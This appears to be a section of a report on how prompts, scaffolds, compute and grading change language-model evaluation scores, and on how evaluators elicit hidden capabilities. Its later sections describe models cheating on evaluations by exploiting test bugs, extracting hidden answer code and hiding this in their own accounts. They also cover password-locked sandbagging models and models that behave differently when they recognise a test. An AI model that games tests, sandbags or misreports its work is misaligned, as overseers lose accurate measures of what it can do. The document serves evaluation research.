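A model asked to check may not consult anything. Shi and colleagues found that commercial models, used through their web interfaces, didn't reliably search even when told to, and it was unclear where their evidence came from. The officer could ask the model to quote the relevant passage from each source word for word and give the source's web address, then search for one or two of the passages on the page. The model can invent quotations too, but this search would reveal an invented one in seconds.

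The time and money a check takes depend mostly on how much the checker has to read. A link check uses no model, and CiteAudit takes about 11 seconds for ten references. Checking whether sources support a claim means reading them, and at Claude Fable 5.2's prices the five papers on the officer's page cost 40 cents. A model at the price listed for CiteAudit, $0.50 per million input tokens, would read all five for 2.5 cents, though it might judge them less well. Human checking costs far more. In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work, at a cost of $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to produce it.

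Ignoring false alarms, a check is worth its cost $c$ per claim if

$$e\,d\,H > c,$$

where $e$ is again the share of claims that are wrong and $H$ is the harm that one uncaught error would do. Suppose a fifth of the references don't support their sentences and the check catches four fifths of these. At 8 cents per reference, it pays whenever an unsupported citation would cost the council more than 50 cents. Almost any citation in a document that informs a decision on speed limits meets that condition. For a casual question in a chat, the harm may well be smaller, and the reader also has to wait while the model opens five papers.

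## How far test scores move with the set-up

Changing only the prompt improved GPT-5's work in GDPval. Other experiments also keep the model and questions fixed and vary the prompt, scaffold or answer format. In some, the model's score changes by more than the usual difference between two competing models, and not always in the direction the experimenters expected.

### One model in three scaffolds

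Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. A question typically takes several steps, such as web searches and file reading, and each has a short answer that a program can mark. The study used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

The baseline scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again. A second scaffold has the same model play three roles: a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater judges the answer. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh prompt. The table shows the Level 2 results, excluding attempts that ended because of a software fault.

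| Model | ReAct baseline | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

A different model scores highest in each column: GPT-5.5 with the baseline, Opus with the rater and Gemini with the plan written in advance. Some of the leads are small enough to be chance.

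Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This held for the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gap was as large for Opus as for Haiku, but it arose differently. Both of the more structured scaffolds helped Opus a great deal, while Haiku did worse with advance planning than with the baseline.

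The better set-up sometimes cost less. Gemini with a plan written in advance had the highest score at Level 2 and the lowest cost, 23 cents per right answer. Across the five models, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt at that level, compared with six for the planner-then-executor scaffold.

### How much of the gain comes from the rater

The rater does something close to verification. It decides whether the latest answer is correct and in the required format. If not, it gives a short reason, and the planner revises the plan. The rater's prompt mentions no lookup tool, so this is roughly an unaided check in the same conversation, apparently with the actor's search results in view.

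Opus gained 28 points in the three-role scaffold, which has a rater, and 27 in the scaffold without one, so the check can't be credited with all 28 points. The two scaffolds have identical tools. Scores were higher with the rater by 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku, but lower by 4 for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini. These differences don't isolate the effect of the check, because the scaffolds also use different planning instructions. Running the three-role scaffold again with a rater that approves everything would isolate it.

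The 28 points in the comparison with the baseline reflect a change of tools as well as a change of loop, because ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace also turned reasoning off in every run to save money, contrary to the registered plan. With reasoning on, a model may do some planning unprompted, which would make the gaps smaller in ordinary use.

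The software fault affects the headline figure most. It ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. Counting these attempts as failures reduces the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out may exaggerate the gap, because the fault occurred after the scaffold had trimmed earlier page visits from a long record, and long records probably come from harder questions. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

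### Other comparisons of scaffolds

The choice of scaffold can change a model's score on coding tests a lot or hardly at all. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) points the other way. Three open-weight models attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds, and the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. These shares sound smaller than they are, because the outcome of a single attempt varies so much. If half of all attempts succeed, the variance is 0.25, and 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation between scaffolds of

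$$\sqrt{0.003 \times 0.25} \approx 2.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two, a far smaller effect than the one on Opus in GAIA. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3, another model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

A model can also get the same score in two set-ups while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It therefore solved six tasks in each scaffold that it missed in the other, and 38 of the 39 in at least one. Some of this difference is probably luck, because an agent that repeats a task in the same scaffold does not always get the same result.

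### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

Much simpler changes can also move a score. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. They started from the public leaderboard HELM's usual prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. The average score was 61.4% with a plain prompt, 66.2% with a request to reason step by step, and 66.3% with prompts that a program had tuned. Using the best prompt for each model raised its average by about six points over the HELM prompt and changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

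The gains were largest where the model had to work out the answer. On medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21% to 35% and matched o3 Mini, which had started 13 points ahead. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions that mainly test knowledge, Claude rose only from 91% to 92%, but it had little room to improve. The smallest model had more room and gained about six points.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning a prompt usually raised scores but sometimes lowered them. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), tuning lifted Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite past two models that had started ahead of it, but two of the tuning methods never found a prompt better than the original.

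Asking for step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy on some kinds of question. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on rules of thumb that allow exceptions. A typical question is whether it is reasonable to infer from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on average. In the wrong answers the researchers read, some models had treated "birds fly" as a claim about every bird or demanded a strict proof.

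The results varied widely between models. Three older models lost 33 to 42 points each, and without them the mean loss was 5.6 points. Four of the 18 models improved, including a version of GPT-4o that gained 17 points. Choosing models with high direct scores also biased the result towards losses, because high scores have more room to fall. Across all 28 models, the mean loss was 3.9 points. The models date from 2023 and 2024, before most models reasoned at length by default, so the experiment mainly shows that a standard way to improve answers can make them worse.

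### Shorter answers and different formats

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that large models can do better on some problems when they write less. Small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%). Hakim ran these 115 problems again on seven models, telling them to keep their answers short, for example under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability to solve these problems, but needless elaboration led them to wrong answers.

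This may be part of the explanation, but some of the gain could also come from how Hakim chose the problems. Large models had done badly on them with one particular prompt, and almost any new wording would improve the results on some of them. Testing a rewording that left the length unchanged would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity.

The scope is also narrow. If the other 92.3% of problems were unaffected, a gain of 26 points on 7.7% of them would add only two points to a large model's total. The reversal in the title, where large models overtook small ones, occurred on two benchmarks that contributed 24 problems in total. Short answers gave the large models no advantage on reading comprehension, where the gap widened slightly. Asking for the answer with no reasoning lowered both groups' accuracy.

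The required answer format can even change the sign of a result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several open models to reason in Greek. All 12 trained versions they compared seemed to have lost some common sense, with a deficit of 3.0 points against the original model. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but required only the letter of the right option, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

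On 300 questions, 1.7 points is five answers, so the result does not show that the training improved common sense. Retraining one model with only the random seed changed moved its overall score by up to 7.7 points. The second test does cast doubt on the loss. The letter-only format does not always help, either. On logic questions, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

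Scores also depend on the program that marks the answers. One early version took the last option a model mentioned as its answer, so a model that gave the right answer and then explained why another option was wrong could lose the point. On one test, this flaw alone made a difference of 29.8 points. On knowledge tasks, such a program would penalise the models that explain their answers most fully.

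### Old models and missing settings

A weak result in a published paper may have nothing to do with the set-up, because the researchers may have tested an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek extracted the details from each paper. They then calculated

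$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}_{\text{best available}} - \text{ECI}_{\text{best tested}},$$

where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The first term is the strongest model on the market when the researchers ran their test, and the second is the strongest model in the paper.

The median gap is 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. It was 10.85 points in the first version of the audit, from May 2026. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

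The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about when researchers ran the tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead shrinks the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.8. The median is 3.5 for the 746 scored papers that give a date, but that could be too low for the others, because researchers who record the date may also take more care over the choice of model. The direction of the gap is the same under every assumption, but the headline figure could be off by a factor of three.

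Gringras and Salahshoor's "publication elicitation gap" measures the effect of testing an old model, or a cheaper version when a stronger one from the same family was on sale. It doesn't measure how well anyone used the model, because each model has only one score on the index. A paper that gave GPT-4o a search tool and a careful prompt has the same gap as one that gave it a bare question on the same day.

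Readers could tell from the settings whether a study used a current model badly, but most papers don't report them. The next table gives the share of full texts that report each setting, counting only the texts where that setting applied.

| Setting | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

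A paper that doesn't report a setting, such as whether reasoning was on, may still have used a good one. These figures show how rarely a reader can tell. The audit did not rerun any tests to see whether a better set-up would change the results, and it found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones.

A study that tested an old model should be repeated with a newer one, while a study that tested a current model with reasoning and search turned off should be repeated on the same model with both turned on. Only the second kind of repeat measures an elicitation gap. About half of the abstracts (52.5%) make the two problems harder to tell apart by drawing a conclusion about AI in general from the particular models tested.

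### Matching the score to the claim

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat the choice of set-up as part of the question. They define the reliability of a ranking as

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the signal is the variation that the tester cares about and the noise is other variation that can change the order. Suppose a model happens to work unusually well in one scaffold. For a council choosing a finished product, this is signal, because staff will use that model in that scaffold. For a researcher who wants to know which model is stronger, it is noise.

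Across 22 agent benchmarks, the reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models inside them. Adding tasks helps less than one might expect. With unlimited tasks and $n$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MA}/n},$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models and $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others. If these are 3 and 2, two scaffolds give a ceiling of 0.75 however many tasks there are, and four scaffolds raise it to 0.86. In the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10.

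A default score is the right one to use for judging what people receive. If the council is deciding whether staff may use a chatbot for briefings, it should test the product at the settings staff will have, with requests like the officer's and no instruction to check. Most staff will not write such an instruction, so a score from a careful scaffold would overstate what they get. The tested defaults must match the ones users actually have, though. HELM's usual prompt does not ask for reasoning, and Starace turned reasoning off, so their scores may differ from what a user of the same model would see.

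A test score from a single set-up is misleading evidence of what a model cannot do. Opus failed 44% of its attempts at Level 2 of GAIA with the baseline scaffold, but 16% with a different scaffold and different tools. A list of tasks beyond its ability based on the first run would have been mostly wrong. Success in any fair set-up is stronger evidence than failure, because it shows that the model can do the task, provided that the model didn't guess or find a leaked answer.

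This asymmetry gives evaluators a reason to try many set-ups, but the highest score will be partly luck, since even among 20 equally good prompts, one will score highest by chance. When Aali and colleagues tuned their prompts, they guarded against this by choosing them on one set of questions and scoring them on another. But they then picked the best of their five kinds of prompt by its test score, so their six-point gain is probably a little too high.

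## How evaluators try to find what a model can do

Failures caused by the set-up matter most to evaluators who look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because a developer may release a model after evaluators find that it lacks such an ability. METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published their methods. Both mostly test software and security skills, but their methods can also measure how much a check would improve a referenced report.

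### Sorting failures

METR's 2024 guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. One reason is that users will try many prompts and tools once a model is released. Another is that a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes this harder.

The evaluator takes the strongest version of the model, trains it to follow instructions and use tools if it can't already, and puts it in the best available scaffold. The model then attempts a *development set*, tasks used only for practice, and the evaluator sorts the model's failures into three types.

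| Type | Meaning | Examples in the guidelines | What to do on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | Submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left; a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | Guessing a fact instead of looking it up; checking every step until the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and accept what remains |
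| Real | No obvious fix | Lacking knowledge of the subject; misjudging probabilities | Try to fix it on the development set and accept what remains |

The evaluator keeps improving the prompts, tools or training until no spurious failures remain on the development set. The evaluator should also address the main real failures and tradeoffs, but may stop after the five most important causes if fixing them only exposes new ones. The model then attempts the test set, which the evaluator did not use to make these improvements.

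If an evaluator using this scheme saw the officer's chatbot skip a check, they would add a reminder before judging what the chatbot can do. Guessed references are harder to deal with, because a model that looks everything up will waste tokens on facts it can already recall correctly.

Counting a spurious failure as a success is a bad idea for factual work. It assumes that the model would have found and repaired the error, but models often fail to do one or the other when they check their work unaided. Rerunning the task with the reminder would show whether the model does both.

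The guidelines also list warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator tuned the set-up too closely to the development tasks. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the total score falls after the evaluator removes or repeats faulty runs, someone may be trying to make the model look weak.

The final report explains every run that fell short of the best possible score, and the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve them. METR had not done a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

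METR's current tests follow the same outline. They estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each test task, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether it had enough tokens. METR (2026) has moved this work to Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

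The staff also look for runs in which the model broke the rules. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden code that contained the answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

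Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models' own accounts didn't reliably disclose this, so AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score. On a knowledge task, the equivalent would be finding the test's answers online.

### Elicitation as an experiment

AISI organises elicitation as a series of comparisons. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that its teams share. A researcher measures a baseline, decides how to analyse the results and runs a small pilot. Researchers vary things such as the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the number of candidate answers. Teams report all results in a common format, including methods that didn't help, so that colleagues don't try those methods again.

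Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this protocol. The network's members are nine countries, including Britain and the United States, and the European Union. It recommends dividing the test items into separate sets:

- two to five items for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompt and settings
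- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

The network says that tuning on the items used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. But with only 40 requests like the officer's, its percentages would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning items matters more than their share. An evaluator with few requests, and only a sentence or two of instructions to tune, should keep most of the requests for the final run.

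Evaluators record each change they make, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They also log the model version, the reasoning effort, the randomness setting, whether safeguards were on, and which company ran the model. The company matters because two companies may run the same model with different context lengths, or one may have compressed the weights to save money. Evaluators can detect a faulty copy of the model by comparing a few early results with the developer's published score.

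Evaluators have to grade every model the same way, but they can use different prompts. Giving two models the same prompt shows which does better with that prompt. To compare what the models can do, an evaluator may need to give each one a prompt that suits it.

AISI now also varies how much computation a model can use. Its *More compute, more capability* describes testing models at several token limits and plotting the score against the limit. Models solved about 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit tested, the model could probably have scored higher with more tokens.

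Extra tokens help most when a model can test its own work, for example by running code. They hardly helped on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that models answered without tools. The officer's page is probably more like HealthBench, unless the model can open the sources.

### Models with a hidden ability

None of these procedures can confirm that the evaluator found everything, because nobody knows the full ability of a real model. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance an elicitation method recovered without it.

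The researchers gave some of the models ordinary password training. For others, they used a method based on *circuit-breaking*, which hides an ability more firmly by disrupting the internal activity behind it. They then tried to bring out the hidden abilities with prompting, *fine-tuning* (further training on examples) and *activation steering* (altering the network's internal activity while it runs).

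On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when possible.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on password-locked models, a different version of steering worked as well as fine-tuning. It alters the activity at selected places in the network. The earlier failure was therefore due to the version of steering used, not to steering in general.

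Hidden abilities that researchers plant may also be easier to recover than those that occur naturally. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that locked models may hide abilities through a different internal mechanism and may still be more likely to show them by chance than models with a natural gap. Their locked models also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out.

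In a password-locked model, one password controls performance on every question, so a little training can unlock them all at once. Skipped checks are similar, since a single prompt got GPT-5 to inspect nearly all its files in GDPval. But there is probably no single change that would let a model recall all the facts it stores but can't retrieve. The success of fine-tuning on password-locked models is therefore better evidence about skipped checks than about facts a model can't recall.

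Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new instead of bringing out what it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate the two. To test factual knowledge, an evaluator could train the model on questions about speed limits in some towns and test it on other towns. Any improvement on the other towns can't come from answers in the training examples.

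A model might also underperform on purpose, and planted abilities let evaluators practise for that case.

### Lower bounds and flattering scores

An elicited score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better set-up may raise it. But safety decisions need an upper bound, some assurance that the model can't do much better.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that elicitation can provide an upper bound only if the test team is more capable than the people it stands in for and the conditions of use stay the same. When better scaffolds or training methods appear, the evaluator has to repeat the test.

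Fine-tuning works only if three further conditions hold: the model underperforms on the training examples as well as on the test, the training penalises this underperformance, and the penalty removes it. Redwood points out that training may not penalise underperformance if the examples come from people who work differently from the model. On one set of research tasks, AI agents asked for their current score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse.

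These conditions are easier to meet for one council than for the whole public. Experienced evaluators can write better prompts than most council staff, so staff using the same chatbot and tools are unlikely to beat the evaluators' best score. But that score would be an upper bound only for those staff, and a new search tool could make it out of date.

An elicited score can also make a model look better than it is. This happens if the evaluator tuned the prompt on the test items, gave the model far more computation than users can afford, or supplied part of the answer through hints.

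Even telling a model whether its answer was right is a hint, and early studies of self-correction gave this hint by using an answer key. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 5 million tokens for each of 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The models could submit repeated answers to each question. In one condition they were told after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other they got only a neutral acknowledgement.

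Repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. The paper's other figures imply that the first attempts scored about 24%, so the models reached about 50% with feedback and 33% without.

Even 33% is more than a user would get, because a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, and the user would have to know which attempt that was. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

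Many attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. In this experiment, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. If such a grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 12 wrong answers is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%.$$

### Limited access and models that notice a test

Outside evaluators often can't use the strongest methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, evaluators see only the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some internal data, such as token probabilities, and *white-box* access lets them inspect and fine-tune the whole model.

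Black-box access therefore rules out the kind of fine-tuning that worked best in *The Elicitation Game*. Evaluators may also have little time. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer may also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the results. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

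Measuring default output needs no special access, because the evaluator can use the same product as the council's staff.

Better access doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. The international network advises evaluators to report any sign of this in the model's reasoning, but warns that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its default score will probably rise more than its score with a check, because the check already prompts it to be careful. The elicitation gap will then look too small. A test made from real staff requests, including their typing errors and missing details, may be harder to recognise than one made from tidy questions.

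### A test for referenced reports

Suppose the council wants to know how much checking would improve its staff's briefings. An evaluator collects 40 real requests for a one-page summary with five references. The chatbot answers each one at the staff's normal settings, and these drafts are the default output. All the other versions start from the same drafts, so differences between drafts can't affect the comparison.

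Three of these versions use the same wording to request a check. The other two are controls, which use about as much computation as the checks but include only a request to improve the writing. After each revision in a control, the model gets a neutral acknowledgement and an invitation to continue, as in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment without feedback. The figures in the table are invented.

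| Version | Session | Search | Sound references | Bad references | References removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | As normal | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Rewrite without search (control) | Same | Off | 124 | 76 | 0 |
| "Check your work" | Same | Off | 126 | 54 | 20 |
| Fresh-context review | New | Off | 128 | 46 | 26 |
| Rewrite with search (control) | New | On | 146 | 48 | 6 |
| Source-based check | New | On | 160 | 16 | 24 |

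A reference is sound if it exists, has the right details and supports the sentence that cites it. Graders open every source to check this, without knowing which version they are marking. The score is the number of sound references divided by the 200 that the requests asked for, so a model can't raise its score by deleting references.

Each comparison answers a different question:

- *"Check your work" against the rewrite without search* isolates the request to check. It adds only two sound references but leaves 22 fewer bad ones, mostly because the model deletes them.
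- *Fresh-context review against "check your work"* isolates the effect of hiding the conversation, including any search results in it.
- *Source-based check against fresh-context review* gives the combined effect of access to sources and the extra computation needed to read them, 16 percentage points in this example.
- *Source-based check against the rewrite with search* isolates the request to check when the model has sources and plenty of computation either way. It is worth seven points.

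Without the second control, the evaluator might credit checking with all of the 20-point difference between the default and the source-based check, though 13 of those points come from searching and working for longer.

The evaluator should choose the wording of the check beforehand, using a separate set of requests. The wording must not reveal how many references are wrong, because an ordinary user wouldn't know. The evaluator should also read the transcripts, because a model may skip the lookups in a source-based check or check references unprompted in a control.

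Forty requests are too few to measure a difference of seven points. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 30 points from page to page, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 9.3 \text{ points}.$$

About 140 requests would reduce it to five points.

The evaluator should publish both the default score, 60% in this example, and the score with the source-based check, 80%. The council should expect 60% from staff who use the chatbot with its default setup. The 80% is a lower bound on what the chatbot can do with its search tool. The evaluator should report each score with its margin of error, the model version, the settings and the cost per page. The evaluator should also choose the source-based check before the final run, rather than pick whichever version scored highest afterwards.
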